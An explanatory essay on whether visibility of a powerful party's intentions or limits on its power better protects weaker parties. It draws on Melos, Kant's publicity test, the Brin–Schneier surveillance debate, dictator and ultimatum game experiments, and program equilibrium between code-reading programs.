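# Visible intentions versus limits on power as protection for weaker parties

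## What visible intentions and limits on power can each do

People, firms and states often have to deal with someone who could do them serious harm and lose little by it. One protection is for the weaker side to learn reliably what the stronger side intends, which is how open-government laws and arms inspections work. The other is to make the harmful act impossible or penalize it, as constitutions and disarmament do. The two are easy to confuse because a ruler or company that opens its books can seem to have limited its own power.

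The *dominant party* is the person, firm, state or other agent able to harm another with little damage to itself. The *weaker party* is the one exposed to that harm and unable to prevent it alone. *Visibility*, or transparency, means the weaker party's reliable knowledge of what the dominant party intends or does. A *limit on power* is anything that removes a harmful option from the dominant party or makes that option damaging for it to use, whatever that party wants. A ruler who hands out offices and money but could take them all back tomorrow has accepted no limit, because the arrangement lasts only as long as the ruler wants it to. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) make the same distinction for authoritarian regimes. On their account, a deal between a ruler and a challenger shares power only if it shifts enough power to make breaking the deal damaging for the ruler.

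### Melos and Kant's test

In 416 BC Athens told the island of Melos what it wanted and why, and a few months later destroyed it. Thucydides, in *The Peloponnesian War*, describes an expedition of thirty Athenian ships, eight more from Chios and Lesbos, and about 3,100 heavy infantry. The Melians, colonists of Sparta, had tried to stay out of the war between Sparta and Athens until Athenian raids drove them into open hostility. The generals sent envoys before doing any damage. In the talks, which Thucydides presents as a dialogue, the envoys pretend remarkably little.

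The Athenians declined to argue about justice, which in their view came up only between equals, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must." They said Melos could not stay neutral because Athens' subjects would take a free island for a sign of Athenian weakness. The Melians could keep their land if they paid tribute and became allies of Athens. The Athenians also told them that Sparta, which they were counting on for help, would not cross a sea that Athens controlled.

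The Melians refused, and the Athenians walled in the city. The Melians twice captured part of the siege lines and once brought in grain, but no Spartans came. That winter, after some treachery inside the walls, the Melians surrendered. The Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children as slaves and later settled five hundred colonists on the island.

Athenian candour was of some use to the Melians. They learned from it that they could submit and live, and they might have done so if they had believed the envoys about Sparta. But Athens had decided what the options were, and knowing about them made none of them better. The knowledge also didn't benefit the whole island, because the Melian magistrates heard the envoys in private, away from the people.

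The Melians made one argument that appealed to Athenian interests. If Athens attacked a neutral, they said, every other neutral would expect the same treatment and become an enemy. The Athenian envoys were not much worried. They thought mainland states, which enjoyed their freedom, would be slow to take precautions. They saw the real danger in islanders and resentful subjects, and considered this a reason to take Melos.

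Immanuel Kant later based a test of justice on the mechanism the Melians had described. In the second appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the rule on which the agent acts, is incompatible with publicity. If a plan works only in secret, or if announcing it would turn everyone against it, Kant took the opposition as a sign that the plan threatens everyone unjustly. One of his examples is a large state that wants to absorb a small state dividing its territory. Kant argued that it could never announce this maxim, because smaller states would unite early or other great powers would fight over the small state. Another example is a state that reserves the right to break its promises whenever its survival is at stake. If it said so openly, other states would avoid alliances with it or ally against it.

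Kant also saw a limit to the publicity test. He wrote that a maxim is not just merely because it can be made public, since a party with decidedly superior power has no need to conceal its plans. He had already relied on this point when discussing revolt within a state, where a ruler with irresistible power can announce that ringleaders will be put to death and loses nothing by doing so.

The example is consistent with the exception. Publicity stops the greater power from absorbing its small neighbour because it alerts others whom that power cannot beat, such as all the small states together or a rival great power that wants the same territory. Athens was stronger than anybody who was willing to come to the defence of Melos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) draws the uncomfortable corollary that the stronger a despot is, the more maxims pass Kant's test. The entry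 also describes a case in which publicity would defeat a plan that most people consider just. If a government announced the date of a raid on the local mafia, the suspects would leave beforehand, but few people would call the raid unjust for that reason. In all these examples, publicity reveals whether somebody is in a position to respond, which depends more directly on power than on justice.

### The argument over watching back

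A citizen whom a police officer has stopped on the street usually has no peers to turn to, unlike Kant's small states. This difference was central to a 2008 dispute about surveillance. David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, had argued in his late-1990s book *The Transparent Society* that freedom is safest when all citizens know enough to hold each other and their government to account. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, thought this argument ignored the unequal positions of the people doing the watching.

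Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, used a police stop as his main example. An officer who learns a person's name can search databases, open a record or add the person to a watch list. The person who asks for the officer's name in return gains nothing comparable. Schneier claimed more generally that existing power acts like an exponent on the value of new information. Taken literally, if the exponent were 3 for the officer and 1 for the citizen, doubling the information of both would multiply its worth to the officer by eight and to the citizen by two, so an even exchange would widen the gap. Schneier gave no such figures, and Brin (2013), in *deep insights on info age problems*, was still complaining that Schneier had never backed the exponent with research. That is a fair criticism of the mathematics, but it doesn't refute the police stop example.

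In *Don't Surrender the Privacy Battle*, the programmer Richard Stallman (2012) imagined a boss and an employee who can watch each other all day, so that each knows as much as the other. The boss, who dislikes baseball, sees the employee at a game and fires him. The employee has seen the boss in a bar, but can do nothing about it unless the boss was breaking the law or has a superior who objects to bars. From 1971 to 1981, Stallman used a shared computer at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, where anyone could watch what anyone else was doing. He remembered people treating each other decently, and thought this was because there were no power differences for the openness to magnify.

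Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, replied that open societies developed to solve the problem of unequal power. He argued that secrets are more useful to the powerful, so elites would exploit their advantage worst in a world full of secrecy. Citizens had coped by setting elites against one another, such as unions against management and regulators against moguls, and by pooling their own limited power in campaigning organisations. He wrote that when police arrested people for recording them, judges threw out the arrests every time, but he cited no cases. In his 2013 post, he also proposed stronger protection for whistleblowers and prizes for henchmen who expose their employers' schemes.

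This is a good answer to anyone who thinks openness is useless, but it mostly concedes Schneier's point about power, because judges, unions and regulators can all penalize a dominant party. Without them, Brin's citizen is in the same position as Stallman's employee, who is well informed but out of a job. Arnold Kling, rereading Brin's book for Econlib in 2013, took its lesson to be that liberty flourishes when the state is accountable and need not depend on the state being weak. But a state is accountable only if someone can make it answer for what it does, and whatever enables them to do so limits the state's power.

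Schneier and Brin hardly disagreed about watching the powerful. Schneier wanted cameras on police officers and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, and he supported laws that open government records and meetings. He argued that forced openness narrows the gap in power when it applies to government and widens it when it applies to ordinary people. In a later blog entry he called organizational transparency "vital to any open and free society." Brin read the end of Schneier's 2008 essay as a swerve towards his own position, which is about half right. They still differed over whether openness can be forced on the powerful alone. Brin doubted it, arguing that elites would decide who counts as an elite, and he asked for one occasion in history when they had let anyone stop them from watching others.

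The secret ballot, which most democracies take for granted, is arguably an example of one-way visibility. It hides how weaker parties vote from landlords or employers who might punish them, while votes in plenary sessions of parliaments are normally open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the nineteenth-century argument over secret voting. Jeremy Bentham favoured secrecy in elections because publicity exposes voters to powerful private interests. John Stuart Mill preferred open voting, but allowed that the secret ballot might be the smaller evil where a few could coerce many.

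### Four uses of knowledge

The value of knowledge about a dominant party depends on whether the weaker party can use it to leave, prepare, combine with others, or punish the dominant party.

Leaving requires an *outside option*, which is what the weaker party gets if it refuses to deal or leaves. Stallman's employee would hardly care about the boss's views on baseball if three other firms wanted to hire him. The Melians, on an island with a hostile fleet offshore, had nowhere to go.

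Someone who learns what another party intends can prepare by storing grain, building walls, hiring a lawyer or going into hiding. This requires little from anyone else, but the strong can prepare too when they learn what the weak intend. Kant gave the example of small states that plan to attack a rising neighbour before it attacks them. If they announce the plan, he wrote, the neighbour strikes first. Their openness then brings on the attack they feared.

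To act together, people need to know something about each other as well as about the dominant party. A worker who would join a strike of thousands will not strike alone. *Common knowledge* helps, meaning that everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. In *Transparency, Protest and Autocratic Instability*, Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2015) studied one source of it, the economic data that autocratic governments publish. In their model, published figures shape what each citizen expects the others to do, so protest becomes more frequent and tracks the government's performance more closely. Their cross-country data fit this prediction, although such data can hardly prove causation. But in the model, more information can make revolt less likely where citizens are already likely to revolt, since good figures may dissuade them.

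Weaker parties still need the power to act on such knowledge. Boix and Svolik (2013) argue in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government* that parties, legislatures and councils help a dictator's allies monitor him, but that the resulting division of power succeeds only when the allies can credibly threaten to rebel.

Punishment means a *sanction*, a penalty that someone imposes on the dominant party after it does harm. Schneier describes the case of Erik Crespo, a seventeen-year-old whom New York police arrested in 2005 over a shooting. Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player, and the detective later denied under oath that he had ever questioned him. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective was indicted for perjury. The recording was decisive because a court was ready to act on it.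 One anecdote cannot show how often that happens, and trials of police cameras address that question more directly. But it does show that the two kinds of protection can overlap. If an officer expects a recording to lead to a conviction, lying becomes risky whatever the officer's character, so visibility helps limit power.

### A worked example

Suppose a weaker party has to decide whether to deal with a dominant party that is equally likely to be kind or hostile. Dealing yields 10 if the dominant party is kind and −20 if it is hostile, while leaving yields 2. If the weaker party cannot see the dominant party's intentions, dealing has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, so it does better to leave and get 2. If it can see them, it deals when the dominant party is kind and leaves when it is hostile, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.

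Decision analysts call this gain of 4 the value of perfect information. Ezawa (2013), in *Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams*, computes it as the average value of the possible pieces of news. He notes that a single piece of news can have a negative value, but the average is never negative.

If the weaker party has no exit and must deal, its expected payoff is −5. Learning that the other side is kind raises that expectation by 15, and learning that it is hostile lowers it by 15, so the average gain from visible intentions is zero. A limit on power that caps the loss at 4 raises the expected payoff from −5 to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3. Only the limit raises the *guaranteed payoff*, from −20 to −4. This is the most a player can secure whatever the others do, which game theorists call the maxmin value.

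The zero holds only if the weaker party can do nothing else with the information. Suppose it can give up 3 to prepare, which cuts its loss from a hostile party to 8. Without visibility, its best choice is to prepare every time, for an average of −2. With visibility, it prepares only against hostile parties, and the average rises to −0.5. So even a trapped party can gain something from a warning if it can prepare.

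Intentions were fixed in the cases so far, but now a kind party has a 0.3 chance of turning hostile after the weaker party has exposed itself. The weaker party can again leave but can no longer prepare. Dealing with a party that is visibly kind at first is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, less than the 2 from leaving. The weaker party leaves whatever it sees, so visibility is worthless. With the cap, dealing with a visibly kind party is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−4) = 5.8. Since half of all dominant parties start out kind, the overall value is 0.5 × 5.8 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.9.

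| Situation | Neither protection | Visibility only | Cap only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit, fixed intentions | 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| No exit, fixed intentions | −5 | −5 | 3 | 3 |
| Exit, kind party may turn | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.9 |
| No exit, kind party may turn | −9.5 | −9.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the top row, visibility protects the weaker party better than the cap does, and a party that can see intentions and leave gains nothing more from a cap. Even without visibility, a cap helps there only if it holds the loss below 6, because otherwise a party that cannot see intentions will still prefer to leave. In the third row, neither protection helps on its own, because a cap doesn't show the weaker party whom to avoid and visible kindness may not last. Without a cap, a visibly kind party is worth dealing with only if its chance of turning unkind is below about 0.27. The cap raises that threshold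 to about 0.57.

A dominant party that foresaw this would want to make a *commitment*, a promise that it will still have reason to keep, or be forced to keep, when the time comes. Without one, a bargain can fail even when both sides know all the facts, because one side would later gain by breaking it. Theorists of war call this a commitment problem.

The numbers are invented, and the example also assumes that the weaker party knows the odds, cares only about averages, and can see the stronger party's intentions without giving anything up or making mistakes. With fixed intentions, a reading that mistook kind for hostile and hostile for kind more than about 27 percent of the time would be useless, the same threshold as for a change of heart. Assurances would often be too unreliable, since a hostile party can give them too. A *costly signal*, an act that a party with other intentions would not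 find worthwhile, is more likely to be reliable enough.

The cap also has no drawbacks in this example, so dealing with a kind party is still worth 10 under it. If the cap reduced that benefit to 6, a trapped party would still be far better off with it (1 instead of −5), but a party that could leave and couldn't see the other's intentions would again choose to leave. Somebody also has to impose the cap, and at Melos nobody could. Finally, the payoffs measure only outcomes, whereas republican political theorists regard exposure to another's uncontrolled power, which they call domination, as a wrong even if no harm follows.

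The most serious simplification in the example is that the dominant party's chance of being hostile is the same whether or not anyone is looking and whether or not a cap is in place. That is why information could never hurt in the example. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) reports that a better memory of the play so far, which cannot harm a lone decision maker, may do harm in a two-player game. Real dominant parties do react. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that civil servants who know that citizens can request their files may move their awkward discussions from paper to conversation. Citizens who then read the files will get too favorable a picture of the office.

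## Dividing money with and without a veto

In real life, dominant parties behave differently when someone is watching or can retaliate. To separate these effects, economists and psychologists vary one condition at a time in the laboratory, mostly with two games in which strangers divide money.

In the *dictator game*, a dictator splits a sum, often $10, with an anonymous receiver, who must accept the split. A dictator who cares only about money keeps it all. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a split and a responder accepts or rejects it. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so the responder has a *veto*, the ability to cancel an outcome for both sides. Game theorists solve this game backwards, starting with the responder's choice. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, because the alternative is nothing. A proposer who expects this and also cares only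 about money offers the smallest amount the rules allow, so the veto gains the responder almost nothing when both players are purely selfish.

The responder's guaranteed payoff is zero with or without the veto. The veto protects the responder only if the proposer fears that the responder would give up money to punish a stingy offer.

### What the veto adds

Proposers in early ultimatum experiments offered far more than the minimum, and one explanation was that people like fair splits. In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) tested this by comparing the ultimatum game with the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot reject the offer. They ran both games with and without real money. If proposers were motivated only by fairness, dictators would be just as generous. With real money, offers in the two games differed significantly, so fairness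 alone could not explain them. Doubling the sum did not change this result. The ultimatum results did not replicate when the money was imaginary, which is a reason to distrust bargaining studies that don't pay their participants.

Later reviews indicate how large the gap is. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4 percent of the sum on average, and responders rejected 16.2 percent of offers. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled 129 papers with more than 41,000 decisions. Dictators gave about 28 percent of the sum on average, and 36 percent of them gave nothing.

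Proposers who face a veto thus offer about twelve percentage points more. Responders don't receive all of that increase, because a rejected offer pays them nothing. If they rejected offers at random, they would receive about 34 percent of the sum on average (40.4 × 0.838). They mostly reject low offers, so their actual average is between 34 and 40 percent. That is still more than receivers get from dictators, but about one pair in six gets nothing.

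### Paying to leave unseen

The 28 percent that dictators give might come from kindness or from a dislike of looking greedy, because the receiver cannot retaliate but usually knows that somebody had money to share.

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, distinguished between these. After each of 40 students had decided how to split $10, they offered the student $9 to leave, in which case the receiver would get nothing and never hear of the game. In terms of money, nobody should want this, because a selfish dictator can keep $10 and a generous one can keep $9 and give away $1. Eleven of the 40 took the offer, as did 9 of 21 in a second experiment. But when receivers would never learn where any extra money had come from, only 1 of 24 dictators took it.

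Of the 43 dictators who had meant to give something to a receiver who would know about the game, 17 changed their minds and left. Dana and colleagues conclude that people often give in order not to disappoint expectations. They sketch a model in which a dictator who gives *m* dollars, and thinks the receiver expects *μ*, has a utility of 10 − *m* − *a*|*μ* − *m*|, where *a* measures how much the dictator minds the gap between gift and expectation. If the dictator thinks the receiver expects $5, giving $5 has a utility of 5 and giving nothing has a utility of 10 − 5*a*, so the dictator gives $5 if *a* is above 1 and nothing if it is below. Leaving quietly has a utility of 9, because a receiver who doesn't know about the game expects nothing. Every dictator would therefore prefer leaving to giving $5, and those whose *a* is above 0.2 would also prefer it to staying and giving nothing.

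The model explains why some people who had kept all $10 then paid a dollar to leave. It can't explain the 26 givers who stayed, since in the model anyone who gives that much would rather leave. Presumably some of them cared about the receiver, as Dana and colleagues accept. Dictators gave less when receivers would not know where the money came from ($1.79 versus $2.67), but with so few dictators the difference could be chance.

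The same article compares these dictators with Gyges, the shepherd in Plato's *Republic* who uses a ring that makes him invisible to murder the king and take the throne. It suggests that invisibility gives people more freedom to do wrong than total power does, because powerful people who can be seen may still feel inhibited. Small gifts between students are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Being seen did not inhibit the Athenians at Melos, who explained themselves to the people they were about to destroy.

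### Room for doubt

An audience also matters less when the dominant party can plead ignorance. In the baseline of an experiment in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), dictators chose between option A, which paid them $6 and the receiver $1, and option B, which paid each player $5, and 74 percent chose B. A second group of dictators knew only that there was a fifty-fifty chance that the receiver's two payments had been swapped, which would make A better for both players. They could click a button to find out for free, but 44 percent did not, and most of those chose A. When the payments were in fact the same as in the baseline, 37 percent of this second group chose B.

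Clicking the button took effort and delayed payment, which may have put people off. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two paper folders, so that looking and not looking took the same effort. They also made the choices anonymous, even to the experimenters. The share of fair choices fell from 78 percent to 22 percent. With only 27 dictators, the exact figures are unreliable, but the drop is at least as large as in the original experiment.

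Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, suggests a kinder interpretation, that some people sincerely think fairness binds them only when they know what their choice will do. That may be true, but the receiver still gets $1. Both experiments compared different groups of people, so they can't show which individuals would be fair in one version and selfish in the other. A recent preprint, *Wigglers and the Willing*, proposes measuring this by having each person make several kinds of allocation, including one with plausible deniability.

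Hiding the harm from its victim has a similar effect. In *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, Li and Cox studied players whom someone else had trusted with money. More of them betrayed that trust when the experimenters obscured the betrayal from the victim, even though the payoffs were the same.

### Knowledge in the hands of someone who can refuse

Responders, unlike receivers, can act on what they learn by rejecting an offer. Van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004), in *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, asked Dutch students to propose a division of 100 chips, each worth twice as much to the proposer as to the responder. An equal split of the money would therefore give the responder about 67 chips. Students offered an average of 58.7 chips when they believed the responder knew the values, and 50.6 when they believed the responder did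 not. The lower offer split the chips almost equally, but it gave the responder only about 34 percent of the money, compared with 42 percent for the higher offer.

van Dijk and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Rachel Croson among several with similar results. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, found that telling responders the size of the sum raised both offers and the chance of rejection. Telling them what other responders were getting on average had about as much effect. Information thus gets responders a better deal and makes them readier to wreck a bad one, which costs them money too.

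Without a veto, hiding the size of the sum seems to matter less. Spiekermann describes a dictator game that Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner ran with 701 members of the public through the website of the German newspaper *Die Welt*. Dictators had either €1,000 or €3,000 to divide, and some receivers would learn which. Giving €500 out of €3,000 looks generous only to someone who thinks there was €1,000. When receivers could not find out, 7.6 percent of dictators with the larger sum gave exactly €500, compared with 2.6 percent when receivers could. So some people do give as if they had the smaller sum, but not many. The experiment differs too much for a strict comparison with the one on Dutch students, whose offers could be rejected.

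### Weak vetoes

A veto can also be partial. Suleiman (1996), in *Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game*, changed the rules so that rejection multiplies both players' shares by a number δ between 0 and 1. This is the ordinary ultimatum game when δ is 0 and the dictator game when δ is 1, because rejection then changes nothing.

Suppose a proposer offers $2 out of $10. If δ is 0, a responder who rejects the offer loses $2 and the proposer loses $8. If δ is 0.9, the responder loses 20 cents and the proposer loses 80 cents. The proposer loses four times as much as the responder in both cases, but loses ten times as much under the full veto as when δ is 0.9. A selfish responder would accept any positive offer whenever δ is below 1, so game theory predicts no change in behaviour. But Suleiman found that offers, responses and beliefs all shifted systematically with δ.

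In a second experiment, van Dijk and colleagues compared a full veto with one that cut both shares by a tenth. Average offers fell from 47.3 chips under the full veto to 38.7 under the weaker one. The students had earlier answered nine questions about how they would divide points with a stranger, and were classed by their answers as "prosocials", who favoured equal or jointly high totals, or "proselfs", who wanted more for themselves or a bigger lead over the other person. Prosocials offered only slightly less under the weaker veto (44.8 chips against 48.4), while proselfs cut their offers from 45.8 to 31.7. The proselfs knew that recipients would dislike this and might well refuse. But even after a refusal, the average proself would still have kept about 61 chips, more than the 54 left over from the average proself offer under a full veto.

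Handgraaf, van Dijk and colleagues (2008), in *Less power or powerless?*, found that offers fell as recipients lost power but rose again when recipients had no power at all. The researchers attribute this to a change in how people see the situation. Allocators feel responsible for a recipient who is powerless, but apparently still see one with a little power as an opponent, though not one they need to fear.

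So a token veto can be worse than none. But recipients with a full veto still get more from proposers than powerless recipients get from dictators, so the finding doesn't mean that weaker parties should give up the power they have. It is also unclear how far the finding extends. Recipients with weak vetoes in the 2004 experiment were still offered nearly 39 percent, well above the average gift in Engel's review, though the two figures come from different people under different instructions. Recipients in the 2008 experiments did not foresee the kindness. They preferred more power to less and expected to do especially badly with none.

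### Relying on conscience

In both experiments by van Dijk and colleagues, prosocials made up more than half of the students who could be classified. They hardly took advantage of a recipient's ignorance or weakness, so a weaker party who could identify them would have little need for a veto. Nine questions were apparently enough to identify them. But the students had nothing to gain by faking their answers. If those answers had determined who divided the chips, some proselfs would surely have given the prosocial ones.

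People can also be sincere about fairness and still misjudge it in their own favour. Spiekermann recounts an ultimatum experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez in which proposers could toss a coin to choose between an equal split of $10 and one that gave them $8. Among proposers, 81 percent considered the toss fair, compared with 51 percent of responders. Proposers thought most responders would agree with them.

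James Konow found something similar after paying students to stuff envelopes at arbitrarily different rates. Dictators, who always had the better rate, kept 59 percent of the joint earnings on average. They then divided money between two strangers who had also been paid at different rates, with nothing to gain themselves. Many still favoured the one with the higher rate, whereas students who had never been dictators split the money equally. An observer who could read these dictators' minds would have seen that they sincerely believed they were being fair.

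Dictator games may also make conscience look stronger than it is by allowing only gifts. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) studied nearly 200 dictators and let some of them also take money from the other player. Giving fell substantially among them, and taking was common. Engel found no significant effect of a taking option across studies, but Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann found one when they reanalysed his data in 2014. This seems a serious objection to counting only gifts, since a dominant party outside the laboratory can usually take.

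A weaker party may not dare to rely on the stronger party's conscience, even when that would have been enough. In *Deterrence-based trust in bargaining* (van Dijk, Makagonova and colleagues, 2017), students could either divide 20 chips themselves or let another player divide 60. They were much more willing to let the other player divide when they could reject the result. In a separate experiment, the players who divided the chips were mostly generous whether or not anyone could reject their division, so the veto did little to improve their behaviour.

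### Small sums and student players

The median sum in the ultimatum experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues reviewed was $10, and people might be less generous, or less willing to reject a low offer, with more at stake. The largest sum was 17.6 percent of a country's annual output per person, or about two months' worth. The predicted offer was less than six percentage points lower for the largest sum than for the smallest. Responders, however, rejected less often when the sum was larger. This makes sense, because someone who turns down a fifth of $10 loses $2, while someone who turns down a fifth of two months' income loses nearly two weeks' income. A veto that costs more to use is a weaker threat, but proposers do not seem to exploit this much, perhaps because a rejection would also cost them more.

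About 64 percent of the results came from groups made up mainly of economics or business students. Oosterbeek and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups' offers and those of other groups. Offers may depend more on where people live. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, 21 men offered 26 percent of $160 on average, while a small group in Japan offered 51 percent of $50. *Social preferences across different populations* describes fieldwork in which people with more exposure to markets made higher offers in both games. Figures such as 28 or 40 percent therefore don't hold for all populations.

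The setting is also odd, because players divide a windfall with a stranger they will never knowingly meet. Some of the dictators who spoke to Dana, Cain and Dawes afterwards thought everyone expected them to keep all $10. In both of the 2004 experiments, every participant played the proposer, so the results show what proposers feared but not what responders would have done.

Experimenters reply that the oddness is deliberate, because reputation and revenge would make it impossible to tell whether a gift came from conscience. Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. In a 1973 study by Samuel Gaertner, a caller with an African American accent pretended to have dialled a wrong number with his last dime and asked white Americans to phone a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask.

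Comparisons within a single laboratory are more trustworthy than the averages because the two groups differ only in what the experimenter changed. None of these experiments gave anyone the power to ruin another person, and someone who gives away $3 of $10 in a dictator game may behave quite differently as a ruler at risk of losing power.

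## Two programs that read each other's code

In the laboratory experiments, dictators could hide their motives by leaving quietly or by not opening a folder. Game theorists have also studied the opposite extreme, in which each player can read the exact rule that will decide the other's move. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) models this with players who submit computer programs that read each other's code before acting. If the weaker party still does badly in such a game, secrecy cannot be the reason.

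### Cooperating with a copy

In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Suppose each gets 3 if both open their space and 1 if neither does. If only one does, that programmer gets 0 and the other gets 5. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Each programmer does better by keeping the space closed, whatever the other does, so if they choose their actions directly, both keep it closed and get 1.

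Now suppose both programmers submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each programmer gets 3. If one programmer submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the programmer who switched gets 1 at most. Neither programmer can gain by changing programs alone, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. Tennenholtz calls this kind of equilibrium, in which players choose programs instead of actions, a *program equilibrium*. The programs cooperate even though the programmers meet only once and care only about their own payoffs.

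Cooperation here depends on commitment as well as visibility. The players cannot replace or overrule their programs after the other side has read them. A programmer who could wait for the texts to match and then defect would do so, and the other programmer would expect this and never cooperate. A submitted program therefore limits its owner's power, even though the owner wrote it.

### What the programs can sustain

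Tennenholtz extended the idea to any game with finitely many players and actions. For each player he defined a *threat point*, or minmax value, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when it responds as well as it can. In a game between two players who may choose at random, this equals the payoff the player can guarantee itself.

He proved that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible, meaning that some combination of the players' strategies produces it, and gives every player at least its threat point. Results like this are called folk theorems. Older ones concern repeated games, where players punish a cheat in later rounds. Programs punish a cheat in the same round, because they have already read its code.

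For any payoffs that meet the two conditions, the proof constructs a single program for every player to submit. The program lists the strategy each player must follow to produce those payoffs. It also lists a punishment for each player, which is the set of strategies the others can use to hold that player to its threat point. The program compares its own text with all the others. If they all match, it plays the agreed strategy for the player who submitted it. If one player's text is different, it plays its part in punishing that player. A player who deviates alone gets no more than its threat point, and the agreement already gave it at least that much, so nobody gains by deviating.

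With two players, no equilibrium can give either of them less than the guaranteed payoff, because a player offered less could submit a program that ignores the other program's text and secures that amount.

### An unequal game

Both players in the prisoner's dilemma have the same choices and payoffs, but the theorem also covers games in which only one player can rob the other. Suppose a strong player chooses whether to share or seize, and a weak player chooses whether to work or stay idle. The strong player's payoff is listed first.

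| | Weak player works | Weak player stays idle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong player shares | 5, 5 | 0, 2 |
| Strong player seizes | 9, 1 | 0, 2 |

If neither player can see what the other will do, the result is (0, 2). The strong player does better by seizing if there is any chance that the weak player is working. The weak player knows this, so it stays idle and gets 2 instead of 1. Both would prefer (5, 5), but the strong player would have no reason to keep a promise to share.

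With visible programs, (5, 5) is an equilibrium outcome. Both players submit the same program. If the two texts match, the strong player shares and the weak player works. If they differ, the strong player seizes and the weak player stays idle. A strong player who submits a different program gets 0, and a weak player who does so gets at most 2.

But (8, 2) is an equilibrium too. Here, when the programs match, the strong player seizes with probability 0.75. The weak player then expects 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2 from working, and the strong player expects 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 9 = 8. If the strong player seized any more often, the weak player would do better by staying idle. The original (0, 2) also remains an equilibrium, since a program that always seizes and a program that always stays idle are best replies to each other. Visible programs therefore make an agreement possible, but they don't guarantee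 that the players will reach one or that it will be fair.

The weak player's outside option, staying idle, sets the least it can get. If the payoff from staying idle is 4 instead of 2, the weak player will work only if the strong player seizes no more than one time in four, and the strong player's best equilibrium changes from (8, 2) to (6, 4). Between 1 and 5, each point added to the idle payoff lowers the strong player's best payoff by one point. Above 5, the weak player has no reason to work.

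### When only the strong player is visible

Now suppose the weak player can see the strong player's strategy, but the strong player cannot see the weak player's. The strong player in effect moves first, by fixing a rule that the weak player responds to. Its best rule is again to seize three times in four, which gives (8, 2). At exactly that rate the weak player is indifferent between working and staying idle, so a cautious strong player might seize 74 percent of the time, which gives (7.96, 2.04).

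The strong player now gets 8, up from 0 in the game where nothing is visible, and the weak player still gets 2. The strong player gains from being visible because the weak player can now rely on the strong player's promise to share a quarter of the time.

Game theorists call the player who commits first the leader. In a two-player game, a leader can generally do no worse than it would have done without leading, because it can commit to the strategy it would have played anyway. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), von Stengel and Zamir proved a stronger result for leaders who can commit to choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Such a leader's payoffs are at least as good as its payoffs without commitment, even if a mediator could have helped the players coordinate. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), they found that most of their conclusions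 fail with three or more players. These theorems are about the leader's payoff, and the example shows that the follower may gain nothing.

The weak player would do better here if the strong player could make only all-or-nothing promises. A strong player who had to choose between always sharing and always seizing would always share, because a weak player who expected seizure would stay idle. Both would then get 5. Being able to promise exactly one quarter raises the strong player's payoff by 3 and lowers the weak player's by 3.

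Being visible doesn't help the weak player if the strong player isn't visible too. If the weak player shows that it will work, the strong player seizes, so the weak player stays idle and gets 2. To get more than 2 from a strong player who can fine-tune its promises, the weak player needs a program that reads the strong player's program and that the strong player can read. It can then threaten to stay idle unless the strong player shares, and the strong player can see that the threat is real. The table below compares the outcomes for three values of the outside option. Its last column shows only the equilibria in which neither player could do better without the other doing worse.

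| Weak player's payoff from staying idle | Nothing visible | Only the strong player's strategy visible | Both programs visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9, 1 | 9, 1 | from 9, 1 to 5, 5 |
| 2 | 0, 2 | 8, 2 | from 8, 2 to 5, 5 |
| 4 | 0, 4 | 6, 4 | from 6, 4 to 5, 5 |

When staying idle earns it nothing, the weak player works even though it knows it will lose nearly everything. It would never carry out a threat to stay idle, because working leaves it with 1 and idleness leaves it with 0. A visible program lets it commit to that threat anyway, much as responders in the ultimatum experiments gave up money to punish a low offer.

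If a limit on power, such as a court, made seizing impossible, the weak player would work and both players would get 5 in every row of the table. The weak player would have to know about the court but not about the strong player's intentions. The strong player might welcome the court when nothing is visible and staying idle is worth 2, since it would get 5 instead of 0. It would resist if staying idle were worth nothing, because its payoff would fall from 9 to 5.

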